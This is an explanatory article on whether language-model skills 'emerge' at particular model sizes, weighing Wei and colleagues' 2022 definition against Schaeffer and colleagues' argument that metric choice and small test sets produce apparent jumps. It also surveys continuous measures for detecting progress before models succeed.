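# Testing AI capabilities across model sizes instead of assuming a threshold size

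## What does it mean for a skill to appear at a certain model size?

Developers usually build large language models, which are computer programs that continue text, in families with much the same design at several sizes. Since about 2020, researchers have noticed that the small models in a family lack some skills that the large ones have, such as three-digit addition. People therefore began to describe skills as appearing at a particular size, as if models in general learned arithmetic at 13 billion parameters. Researchers can check such claims by testing the skill across the whole family, with measures fine enough to detect partial progress, and looking at how the results change with size.

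### Size, loss and prompting

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. An English token averages about 0.7 of a word, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. During training, the model goes through an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. GPT-3 was a family of eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

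Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per training token. For the largest GPT-3 model, that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3.15×10²³ FLOP. Model scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training compute. The three tend to rise together, so people often say "size" without specifying which they mean, but they don't always. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model Gopher but used about the same compute, because it trained on about four times as much text.

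The usual measure of how well training has gone is the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of N tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave each a tenth would have a loss of about 2.3. Lower is better.

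Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity, commonly of the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b},$$

where C is training compute and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the models they have already trained. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor L∞ by the same factor. Published curves of this kind span more than seven orders of magnitude.

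Most people want to know how well a model performs downstream tasks, such as adding, translating or answering exam questions, rather than how well it predicts the next token. A scaling curve plots performance on one such task against model scale, usually with scale on a logarithmic axis.

Most of the curves in this debate come from few-shot prompting. The tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt, such as three sums with their answers, followed by a new sum for the model to solve. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them through further training on a chosen set of examples. One-shot prompting uses one solved example, and zero-shot prompting uses none. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that GPT-3's scores rose with model size under all three methods, and fastest under few-shot prompting. The shape of a scaling curve therefore depends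 partly on the prompting method.

### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which performance on a downstream task did not improve as smoothly with scale as the loss did. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a scaling curve, performance stays flat near chance (25% on a four-option test, about zero where the model must write out an answer) until the models reach some critical scale, then rises well above chance. The definition also requires that the rise could not have been predicted by extending the trend of the smaller models.

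Deciding which tasks count as emergent takes some judgement, because "near chance" has no sharp boundary. Wei and colleagues hand-sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models, and two of them had to agree on each task labelled emergent. By their lists, 67 tasks were emergent; 58 improved smoothly with scale, without a visible threshold; 45 stayed at chance for every model; and 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few test items. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task fell into which group. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, although arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples.

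*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, reports that the 2022 definition is still the one most used in academic work. In the press, "emergent" often means any skill that a model picks up from next-token prediction without explicit training for it, regardless of how scores change with model size. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose 2025 proposal the survey adopts as its standard, require evidence of a new and simpler mechanism inside the network, and hold that test scores alone can't establish emergence. The 2022 definition is based only on behaviour, which makes it easy to apply, but whether a skill counts as emergent then depends on which models researchers test and how.

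### One skill, several thresholds

The emergence threshold is the scale at which performance first rises clearly above chance for a given family of models. The table lists some thresholds that Wei and colleagues report for models from 2020 to 2022. The last column adds the next smaller model in the same family. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, from history to law, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

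| Task | Family | Smallest model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3×10²² | 6.7 billion |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | about 10²³ | 29 billion |
| Four- to five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1×10²³ | 13 billion |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1×10²³ | 13 billion |
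| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5×10²³ | 7.1 billion |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5×10²³ | 7.1 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5×10²⁴ | 62 billion |

The two arithmetic rows at the top cover the same BIG-Bench task, which mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 rose above chance on it at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. More compute does not explain why GPT-3 succeeded at a smaller size. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model (apparently the one the paper's appendix lists as 27 billion) scored near zero even though it used 2.30×10²² FLOP, practically the same as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, and had more than twice as many parameters.

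Something other than scale must have made the difference. One possibility is the amount of training text, since the LaMDA model trained on 132 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion. The contents of that text also matter. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy on arithmetic correlates closely with how often the particular numbers occur in the training text. Models also use a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which splits long numbers at unpredictable places, and arithmetic is harder for a model that receives 4237 as "42" and "37" than for one that receives four digits. The two families differed in several of these respects at once, so the comparison can't show which one mattered, but it does show that the figure of 13 billion parameters is specific to GPT-3.

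Even within the LaMDA family, it is unclear whether the threshold reflects model size alone. The 68-billion-parameter model was also trained on more data than the 29-billion-parameter model, with 292 billion tokens, more than twice as many.

The size at which a skill appears also depends on how high performance has to rise. Brown and colleagues found that on plain three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got fewer than one sum in ten right, while the 175-billion-parameter model got 80.2%. The table's 13 billion is therefore the size at which GPT-3 began to succeed occasionally. For reliable addition, the threshold would be somewhere between 13 and 175 billion, but it can't be narrowed further because the GPT-3 family has no model in between.

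There are gaps like that throughout the table. Gopher's two largest models have 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a factor of almost 40, so the TruthfulQA entry doesn't show whether Gopher would have passed at 20 billion or only at 200 billion. A curve with so few points will look abrupt even if the underlying improvement is gradual. The result also depends on how the task is worded. Wei and colleagues mark another BIG-Bench arithmetic task as emergent at 1 billion parameters, but they class five versions of a simpler one as smoothly improving.

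"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" acknowledges that the scale at which an ability first emerges is "not an immutable property of the ability" and that better training data might lower it. The paper also disclaims any aim of showing that a particular scale is required. In discussing MMLU, however, it suggests that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require a model past the threshold, at least if the model cannot look anything up. Later evidence counts against that suggestion. In a 2025 analysis summarised by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared 1,186 publicly ranked models on six benchmarks including MMLU and found that gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the smallest model in the MMLU rows above.

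### The Word in Context episode

Each item in the Word in Context test gives two sentences that share a word, and the model must say whether the word means the same in both, so guessing scores 50%. The full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 49.4% with few-shot prompting. BERT-Large, a much smaller model from 2018, scored 69.6% after being fine-tuned for the task.

Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might explain its failure. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its computation at each token can't use later tokens. BERT is bidirectional, so it uses context on both sides, which seems useful for comparing two sentences. To remedy the problem, they proposed training a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3. Chinchilla's failure two years later, with somewhat more training compute (about 5×10²³ FLOP), was consistent with this explanation, since Chinchilla also processes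 text from left to right.

Then Google trained PaLM, another left-to-right model, and its version with 540 billion parameters and 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP scored above chance on Word in Context. Wei and colleagues present this as a warning against concluding from a failure that a design cannot do something. The result is fairly good evidence for that warning because the big improvement came between PaLM's own 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter models, which were trained on the same number of tokens, so scaling up was enough to produce it. A comparison with GPT-3 would prove little, since PaLM also differed from it in training data and details of architecture.

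Brown and colleagues may still have been right about the design, because a left-to-right model can overcome a handicap by being large and still have the handicap. BERT-Large had already done well on the test at a tiny fraction of PaLM's size, although the comparison is not like for like, because BERT was fine-tuned and PaLM saw only a prompt. We therefore learn little from a threshold alone. As of 2020, no prompted left-to-right model of any size had succeeded, and in 2022 one with 540 billion parameters did, but throughout that time a small model of another kind, trained for the task, could do it.

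### First seen, needed, not worth testing

Someone who says that three-digit arithmetic appears at 13 billion parameters may mean that this is the smallest size at which anyone has seen the skill, that a model needs to be at least that large to have it, or that smaller models aren't worth testing for it. People switch between these claims without noticing, but each needs different evidence.

The table above lists the smallest size at which each skill has been seen, given the models, prompts and scoring that the testers used. These sizes can be accurate and still be poor guides to the next family of models. They can also be revised downward if a new, smaller model succeeds or a better test finds the skill in a smaller model that already existed.

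The claim that a skill needs a certain model size is much stronger than the claim that it appeared at that size, because it covers every smaller model that could be built, with any data and training method. A single counterexample disproves it, and counterexamples are not rare. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which larger models from other families had failed. Instruction following and step-by-step reasoning also later appeared in models much smaller than those first reported to have them.

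*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) gives another example, from arithmetic. It describes fine-tuning GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, with each number split into its digits beforehand. The model learned to add and subtract numbers that were not in its training data. When it was fine-tuned without the splitting, it did very badly on four- and five-digit problems. In the table, GPT-3 began to solve problems of that length only at 175 billion parameters.

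The result has limits. The model still could not multiply, and it was trained specifically on sums, unlike a general model that can add when asked. Showing GPT-3 the split digits in a prompt, without further training, gave worse results than Brown and colleagues had originally reported. The evidence therefore supports only a narrower claim, that with GPT-3's training data, its way of splitting numbers into tokens and a few-shot prompt, long addition required a model somewhere above 13 billion parameters.

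Some skills probably do have a minimum model size. Wei and colleagues point out that a task requiring a certain number of sequential computing steps may need a network with roughly that many layers, and that a model answering factual questions from memory must have enough parameters to store the facts. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a figure nearly as definite as those in the table. A model can also get around these limits by writing out intermediate steps instead of doing them all internally, or by looking up facts in an external store.

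Even if a skill did have a firm minimum size, the advice not to test smaller models would be unsafe, because the only way to find that minimum is to test models on both sides of it. The two arithmetic thresholds also show that the minimum for one model family can mislead about another. A tester who treated LaMDA's 68 billion parameters as a general rule would have skipped the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had begun to succeed with about a fifth of the parameters and a fifth of the compute. Small models can also make progress that their scores don't show. On the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined more closely, LaMDA models got steadily better at predicting the correct answers as they grew, even at sizes where they scored no better than chance.

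## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

A model can get steadily better at producing an answer while its test score stays at zero, if the test gives credit only when the whole answer is right. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that exact match, which gives a fully correct answer 1 and anything else 0, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", but they considered this at best an incomplete explanation. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of measure could account for the reported jumps, with too few test items as a secondary cause. They expressed the idea in a short calculation, then tested it on GPT-3, published BIG-Bench results and image networks.

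### From loss to exact match

Suppose that a model's average loss per token, written ℓ here, falls as a power of its number of parameters N:

$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only for illustration, and any smoothly falling loss would do. Because the loss is a negative logarithm of probability, the probability of a correct token is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)},$$

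which rises smoothly as the loss falls. Now take a task whose answer is L tokens long. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p).$$

The table shows this calculation for a five-token answer. Its last column gives the chance that a model gets every item wrong on a 100-item test.

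| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of scoring zero on 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.1% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 16.8% | 1.5 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59.0% | 0.5 | practically 0 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.2 and the expected number of wrong tokens falls by one. Exact match gains less than 3 points in the first step and 42 in the last. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the slope of the curve as L·p^(L−1) in this notation. Raising p by one percentage point therefore adds about 0.04 points of exact match when p is 0.3, and about 3.3 points when p is 0.9. Longer answers make the contrast greater. With 20 tokens, exact match rises from 12% at p = 0.9 to 82% at p = 0.99.

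The table's rows are not evenly spaced in model size, though. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 divides the loss by 3.4, while going from 0.3 to 0.5 divides it by only 1.7, so under the power law the last step takes more than twice as many doublings of the parameter count as the first. The rise in exact match is therefore less steep on a plot against model size than it looks in the table. The calculation best explains the long flat stretch before the rise.

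A small test makes that stretch look even flatter. A test's resolution is the smallest success rate that can be distinguished from zero. With 100 items and one attempt at each, no score between 0 and 1% is possible. The weakest model in the table succeeds about once in 410 attempts, so it will usually score zero on such a test. A tester would need more than 1,200 items to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Repeated attempts at each item also improve resolution.

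We can apply the same arithmetic in reverse to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. Berti and colleagues list accuracies of 1% at about 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If each answer were three tokens long, one per digit, these scores would correspond to values of p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. On that assumption, p rises by roughly 0.21 over the first doubling in size and by an average of 0.13 over each of the nearly four doublings that follow, with no sudden change. This only shows that the scores are consistent with steady improvement, because GPT-3's tokens don't line up with digits and the values of p were calculated from the scores rather than measured separately.

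### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their predictions on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After two solved examples, each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By that measure, performance improved gradually with model size. It also worsened roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as L(1−p) predicts.

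Schaeffer and colleagues then returned to exact match and generated more test items. On the larger tests, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, and exact match fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected from p^L. This is stronger evidence than the edit-distance result because models that had appeared to have no success showed some under the same strict measure. They do not report how many items they added, a number that would have helped anyone planning a similar test.

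Berti and colleagues are not persuaded. They see irregularities in the edit-distance curves, and they object that the plot for the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a climb from under 10% to nearly 100% look mild. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a "qualitative" match between the formula and the data, and give no error bounds or statistical test.

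The complaint about the axis seems only partly right. A logarithmic axis is the natural way to show that small models score above zero, and p^L itself predicts a large rise on an ordinary axis, so a large rise does not count against the explanation. But Schaeffer and colleagues overstate the case when they write in their captions that the claimed abilities "evaporate", because the largest model could do sums that the others nearly always got wrong. And with only four models, the largest 26 times the size of the next, no measure can establish that performance improved smoothly between them.

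### The Brier score and the BIG-Bench results

Several other model families with reported jumps, such as PaLM and Gopher, were closed to outside researchers, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real change in a model ought to show under every reasonable measure of a task, while a jump that came from the scoring would show only under certain measures. To look for jumps they used an emergence score from earlier work. For models in order of size, with results y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

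$$\pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

with a plus sign if the best result belongs to a larger model than the worst. A high value means that the total gain is many times the typical step between neighbouring models. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures, at most five showed any sign of emergence by this score.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines the list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei compiled by hand. These abilities appeared under four of the 39 measures, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

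The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two measures are, because measures that testers use on most tasks will account for most of the claimed cases whatever their cause. The analysis also counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100, which Berti and colleagues consider too strict. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would produce a score of only 8.5. The strictness is defensible, because those models improve at every step and the 2022 definition requires a flat stretch first. But even accuracies of 25%, 25.5%, 26% and 80% would only just pass, with a score of 110.

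Schaeffer and colleagues had a more direct test for LaMDA, because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. They took tasks on which LaMDA appeared to jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which uses all the probabilities that the model gave to the options. In the form that *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives for N items with C options each, it is

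$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where ŷ is the model's probability for an option and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. On a four-option item, a model that is certain and right gets 0, one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, and one that is certain and wrong gets 2. For a single yes-or-no outcome, Schaeffer and colleagues use a simpler version, (1−p)², where p is the probability of what actually happened. If p goes from 0.49 to 0.51 on a two-option item, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while this version of the Brier score moves only from 0.260 to 0.240.

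LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Only the scoring changed, so the comparison is clean, but it is small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks, and on one, involving Swahili proverbs, they find no jump under the original measure either.

The LaMDA result also answers part of an objection that Wei and colleagues had raised in advance. They had argued that a lack of partial credit couldn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grade also has a cutoff. This reply works better for some tasks than for others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes a score with a cutoff as the probability that some underlying quantity exceeds a fixed value. If the items in a test vary widely in difficulty, they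 will pass the cutoff at many different model sizes, and the average score will rise gradually. Gradual improvement produces a sharp rise only if most of the items pass the cutoff at about the same size.

### Producing jumps in image networks

To show that scoring alone can produce a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for one where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new measure, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for certain cutoffs that share rose abruptly at a particular network size.

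The researchers also tested networks that recognise handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images rose gradually as the networks got larger. When they gave credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row, the same networks appeared to acquire the skill suddenly. This effect was stronger when they plotted fewer network sizes.

Miranda, in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), describes this as an "interventional experiment" that reverses the work on GPT-3. The researchers start with a smooth curve, change only the measure, and get a jump. This is good evidence that a measure can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly, but it can't show that this happened with any particular language model, since the researchers chose the cutoffs to get the effect.

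### When tokens and items differ

The formula p^L assumes that each token of an answer is right or wrong independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues state in a footnote that this is not true. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can make more than one digit wrong.

Assuming that token errors are independent can greatly change the predicted score. If a model always got either all five tokens right or all five wrong, then with p = 0.3 it would score 30% on exact match instead of 0.2%, and its exact-match score would improve as evenly as its count of wrong tokens. Real models are presumably somewhere between that extreme and full independence. For the two GPT-3 tasks, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, which suggests that independence was a tolerable approximation.

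Zhao and Ren show that defining the probability differently removes the need to assume independence. Let q be the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps were right. If q is the same at every step, the chance of completing r steps is q^r. This definition suits language models because testers normally compute the loss on each token of an answer with the correct earlier tokens already in place.

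Using p^L with an average p is also misleading when test items differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the items are easy for a model, with p = 0.9 for each token, and half are hard, with p = 0.1. The average is 0.5, for which the table gives an exact-match score of 3.1%. The actual score would be about 29.5%, nearly all of it from the easy half. So p^L is a reasonable guide for a uniform task such as four-digit addition, but on a test with many kinds of items it will predict too long a flat stretch and too steep a rise.

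Some observations don't fit the argument that scoring causes the jumps. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, praises Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of multistep tasks but says that "this is not the full story", because models also improve in jumps on single-step predictions and under continuous measures. New experiments in later studies, including *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), support his view. Xia Hu, a computer scientist at Rice University, predicts in the Quanta article that even if scoring explains the jumps in existing models, it probably won't explain those in larger ones, which will borrow knowledge from other tasks and models. He offers no evidence there for this prediction.

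### Hindsight and forecasting

Showing that a curve is smooth after all the models have been built is much easier than predicting where the next model will fall on it. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that a smooth substitute measure would be very significant if it let people predict exact match in larger models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. In 2022, his own group had found hidden progress on six BIG-Bench tasks but could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

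Wei also considers whether jumps come from testing too few model sizes. He grants that a curve with enough points would probably look smooth, since nobody expects one extra parameter to transform a model. But he argues that scores would still be flat up to some size and rise after it, and that extending the flat part would not predict the rise. Schaeffer and colleagues have an answer to this, because with enough test items the flat part is no longer flat. Its slope may not be informative enough to support a forecast, however.

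Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that the abilities are "still unpredictable" because the paper doesn't explain which measures will show an abrupt improvement, or when. The first criticism seems too harsh, because the calculation identifies the measures to be wary of, namely those that require many tokens to be right at once and those with a cutoff. But it doesn't give the model size at which the rise will come.

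In principle, one could estimate p in small models, extend its trend and raise the result to the power L, but the last step magnifies any error. For a task with 50 steps, a forecast of p = 0.97 implies a success rate of 22%. If the true value is 0.99, the model will succeed 60% of the time.

For many tasks, nobody knows what the steps are. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, illustrates this in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get gradually higher, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can measure height, but for a complex reasoning task we often can't say what corresponds to height until someone has solved the task. Barak concludes that even if we could perfectly forecast a model's loss, we might not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that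 a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

Schaeffer and his co-authors made more modest claims over time. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's AI institute, Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) called the choice of measure "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The NeurIPS conference version, later that year, called it "possibly responsible for some" of them.

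*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, June 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. The score depends on whether the correct option beats a few specific wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well. In a podcast interview that September, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), Schaeffer said that "the jury is definitely still out" on whether emergent abilities exist. He wanted people to learn from the 2023 paper that predicting a capability requires considering the trend in the model, the measure and the number of test items together.

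### Does a nearly right answer count?

Wei's other main objection is that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. He writes that 37 is perhaps closer than −2.591, but that giving 37 partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and that any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary.

Miranda answers in the AIhub interview that we don't treat people this way. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, and nobody concludes from one slip that the pupil can't do mathematics. Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They say that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether human judgement has such a threshold.

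The comparison with school has a weakness, because a teacher gives partial marks for a sound method, while token edit distance compares only the answers. Berti and colleagues illustrate this with 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, the answers 2724 and 9723 are both one edit away from the correct one, although the first is wrong by 7,000 and the second by 1. A model could also get some digits right without being able to add in general. The last digit of this sum depends only on 7 + 7, so a model that had learned nothing about carrying could still produce it. A smooth rise in partial credit may therefore reflect progress on easier parts of the task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for real mastery of the task, and that the mathematical form of the measure can't settle it.

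Wei is surely right that exact match is the measure to use when deciding whether to rely on a model's sums. An accountant has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five, and Barak notes that one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can throw off everything after it. But exact match is a poor way to tell whether smaller models are making progress, because an answer with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures for forecasting, and they advise anyone who prefers exact match to collect enough test data to measure the low success rates of small models.

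## Which measures show progress before a model succeeds?

Several measures can show improvement in a model that still fails a task outright. Some use the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, so the tester needs more access than an ordinary user has. Others need only the model's replies and a way to check them. All of these measures can mislead, though in different circumstances.

| Measure | What it computes | What the tester needs | When it misleads |
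|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | How likely the model is to write one reference answer | Token probabilities | Many other answers would also be right |
| Share among the options | The right option's part of the probability on all options | Token probabilities for every option | The model would rarely write any of the options |
| Edit distance | Changes needed to turn the reply into the reference answer | The reply | Wrong answers closely resemble right ones |
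| Success rate over many attempts | The share of sampled replies that pass a check | Many samples and an automatic check | Guesses often pass |
| Steps completed | How far the model gets through a long task | A task with recognisable milestones | A few steps hold most of the difficulty |
| Time horizon | The length of task that the model completes half the time | Many tasks that people have also done | The model passes nearly all the tasks, or real work differs from them |

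### The probability of the right answer

For a question x whose correct answer has the tokens y₁ to y_L, the log-probability of the answer is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the natural log of the probability that a model writes the correct answer rises from −13.8 to −6.9 between a smaller model and a larger one. The probability has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, but both models would probably score zero on a test of 100 such questions.

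In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the log-probability of the right answer follows training compute. They tested five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using many checkpoints (copies of a model saved part-way through training), and calculated the correlation separately for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions, and few other measures of a single question follow compute as closely.

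The log-probability of a correct answer does not measure how often a model succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a task may have many correct solutions, as most programming problems do, and the log-probability covers only the one the tester wrote down. Even a single answer can be split into tokens in different ways, with at least three for "123" in GPT-4's vocabulary. Models that write out their working before they answer create another difficulty, because the right answer may be very unlikely straight after the question but very likely after the working.

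### The share among the options

The log-probability of the right answer can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. A larger model may simply have become better at recognising what sort of words should come next. Dividing by the total for all the options removes that common rise:

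$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right option})}{\sum_j P(\text{option } j)}.$$

Take a four-option question on which two of the wrong options are too unlikely to matter. The right answer and the remaining wrong one might develop like this:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | −3.91 | −1.61 |
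| Share of the right answer | 40% | 44% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on this question | 0 | 0 |

The right answer has become ten times as likely, but the larger model still picks the same wrong option. Whether an even larger model will get the question right depends on which of these two answers gains probability faster.

Schaeffer and colleagues trace the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to wrong options. In their example, a model that assigns the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrongly if it all falls on one of them. In their data, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude among cases with the same probability on the right one.

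They also measured how each stage of scoring weakened the correlation with compute. Moving from the correct answer's log-probability to its share of the probability across all the options cut the proportion of ARC Challenge questions with a correlation above 0.75 from about 90% to 40%. Moving to accuracy reduced the correlations further. The Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, did not restore the correlation lost in the first step. A score that changes gradually can therefore still be a poor guide to the effect of scale.

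These correlations are for single questions, though, and average accuracy over a whole test may follow compute better than accuracy on a typical question does. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply cancel out. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. They leave open how much also modelling the wrong options would improve forecasts.

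Another weakness of the share is that it can compare answers the model would hardly ever give unprompted. The smaller model in the table has a share of 40%, but its two leading options have a combined probability of 0.05, so about 95% of the time it would write something that isn't on the list.

### Similarity to a reference answer

A tester who sees only a model's replies can compare them with a reference answer. One measure for this is edit distance, which showed gradual improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic. Another is BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, which is based on how many short runs of words the reply and the reference share. CodeBLEU also compares the structure of programs.

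*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) tested CodeGen, a family of code-writing models with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on tasks that included repairing 100 faulty Java methods. Exact match was at or near zero at every size, while BLEU and CodeBLEU, which give partial credit, produced middling scores.

These scores do not show that the models could partly repair a method. In one item, the fix is to delete the only statement in the method's body. A model that returned the faulty code unchanged would reproduce all nine tokens of the correct version, plus six extra ones, without repairing anything. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an answer scores higher for resembling the reference, whether or not it is correct or useful.

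Similarity scores can also fall when a model has lost no skill. On an altered version of the repair task, the largest CodeGen model did much worse under one of the prompts because it began with a comment and spread its code over several lines, as programmers normally do, while the test's expected output was all on one line.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that none of their tasks showed emergence, but their criterion could hardly have detected it. They count a model family's scores as predictable if they lie within 0.10 of a straight line on average. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 80% for the four models would pass that test, despite the sudden leap.

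### Trying thousands of times

Running a program is a better check than comparing its text with a reference, because a correct program passes however its author wrote it. The difficulty is that small models pass so rarely. Hu and colleagues deal with this by letting the number of attempts depend on how hard the item is for the model. In their method, PassUntil, the tester draws random answers from the model one at a time, checks each immediately and stops when r of them have passed. If that took K samples, the estimated success rate is

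$$\hat{P} = \frac{r}{K}.$$

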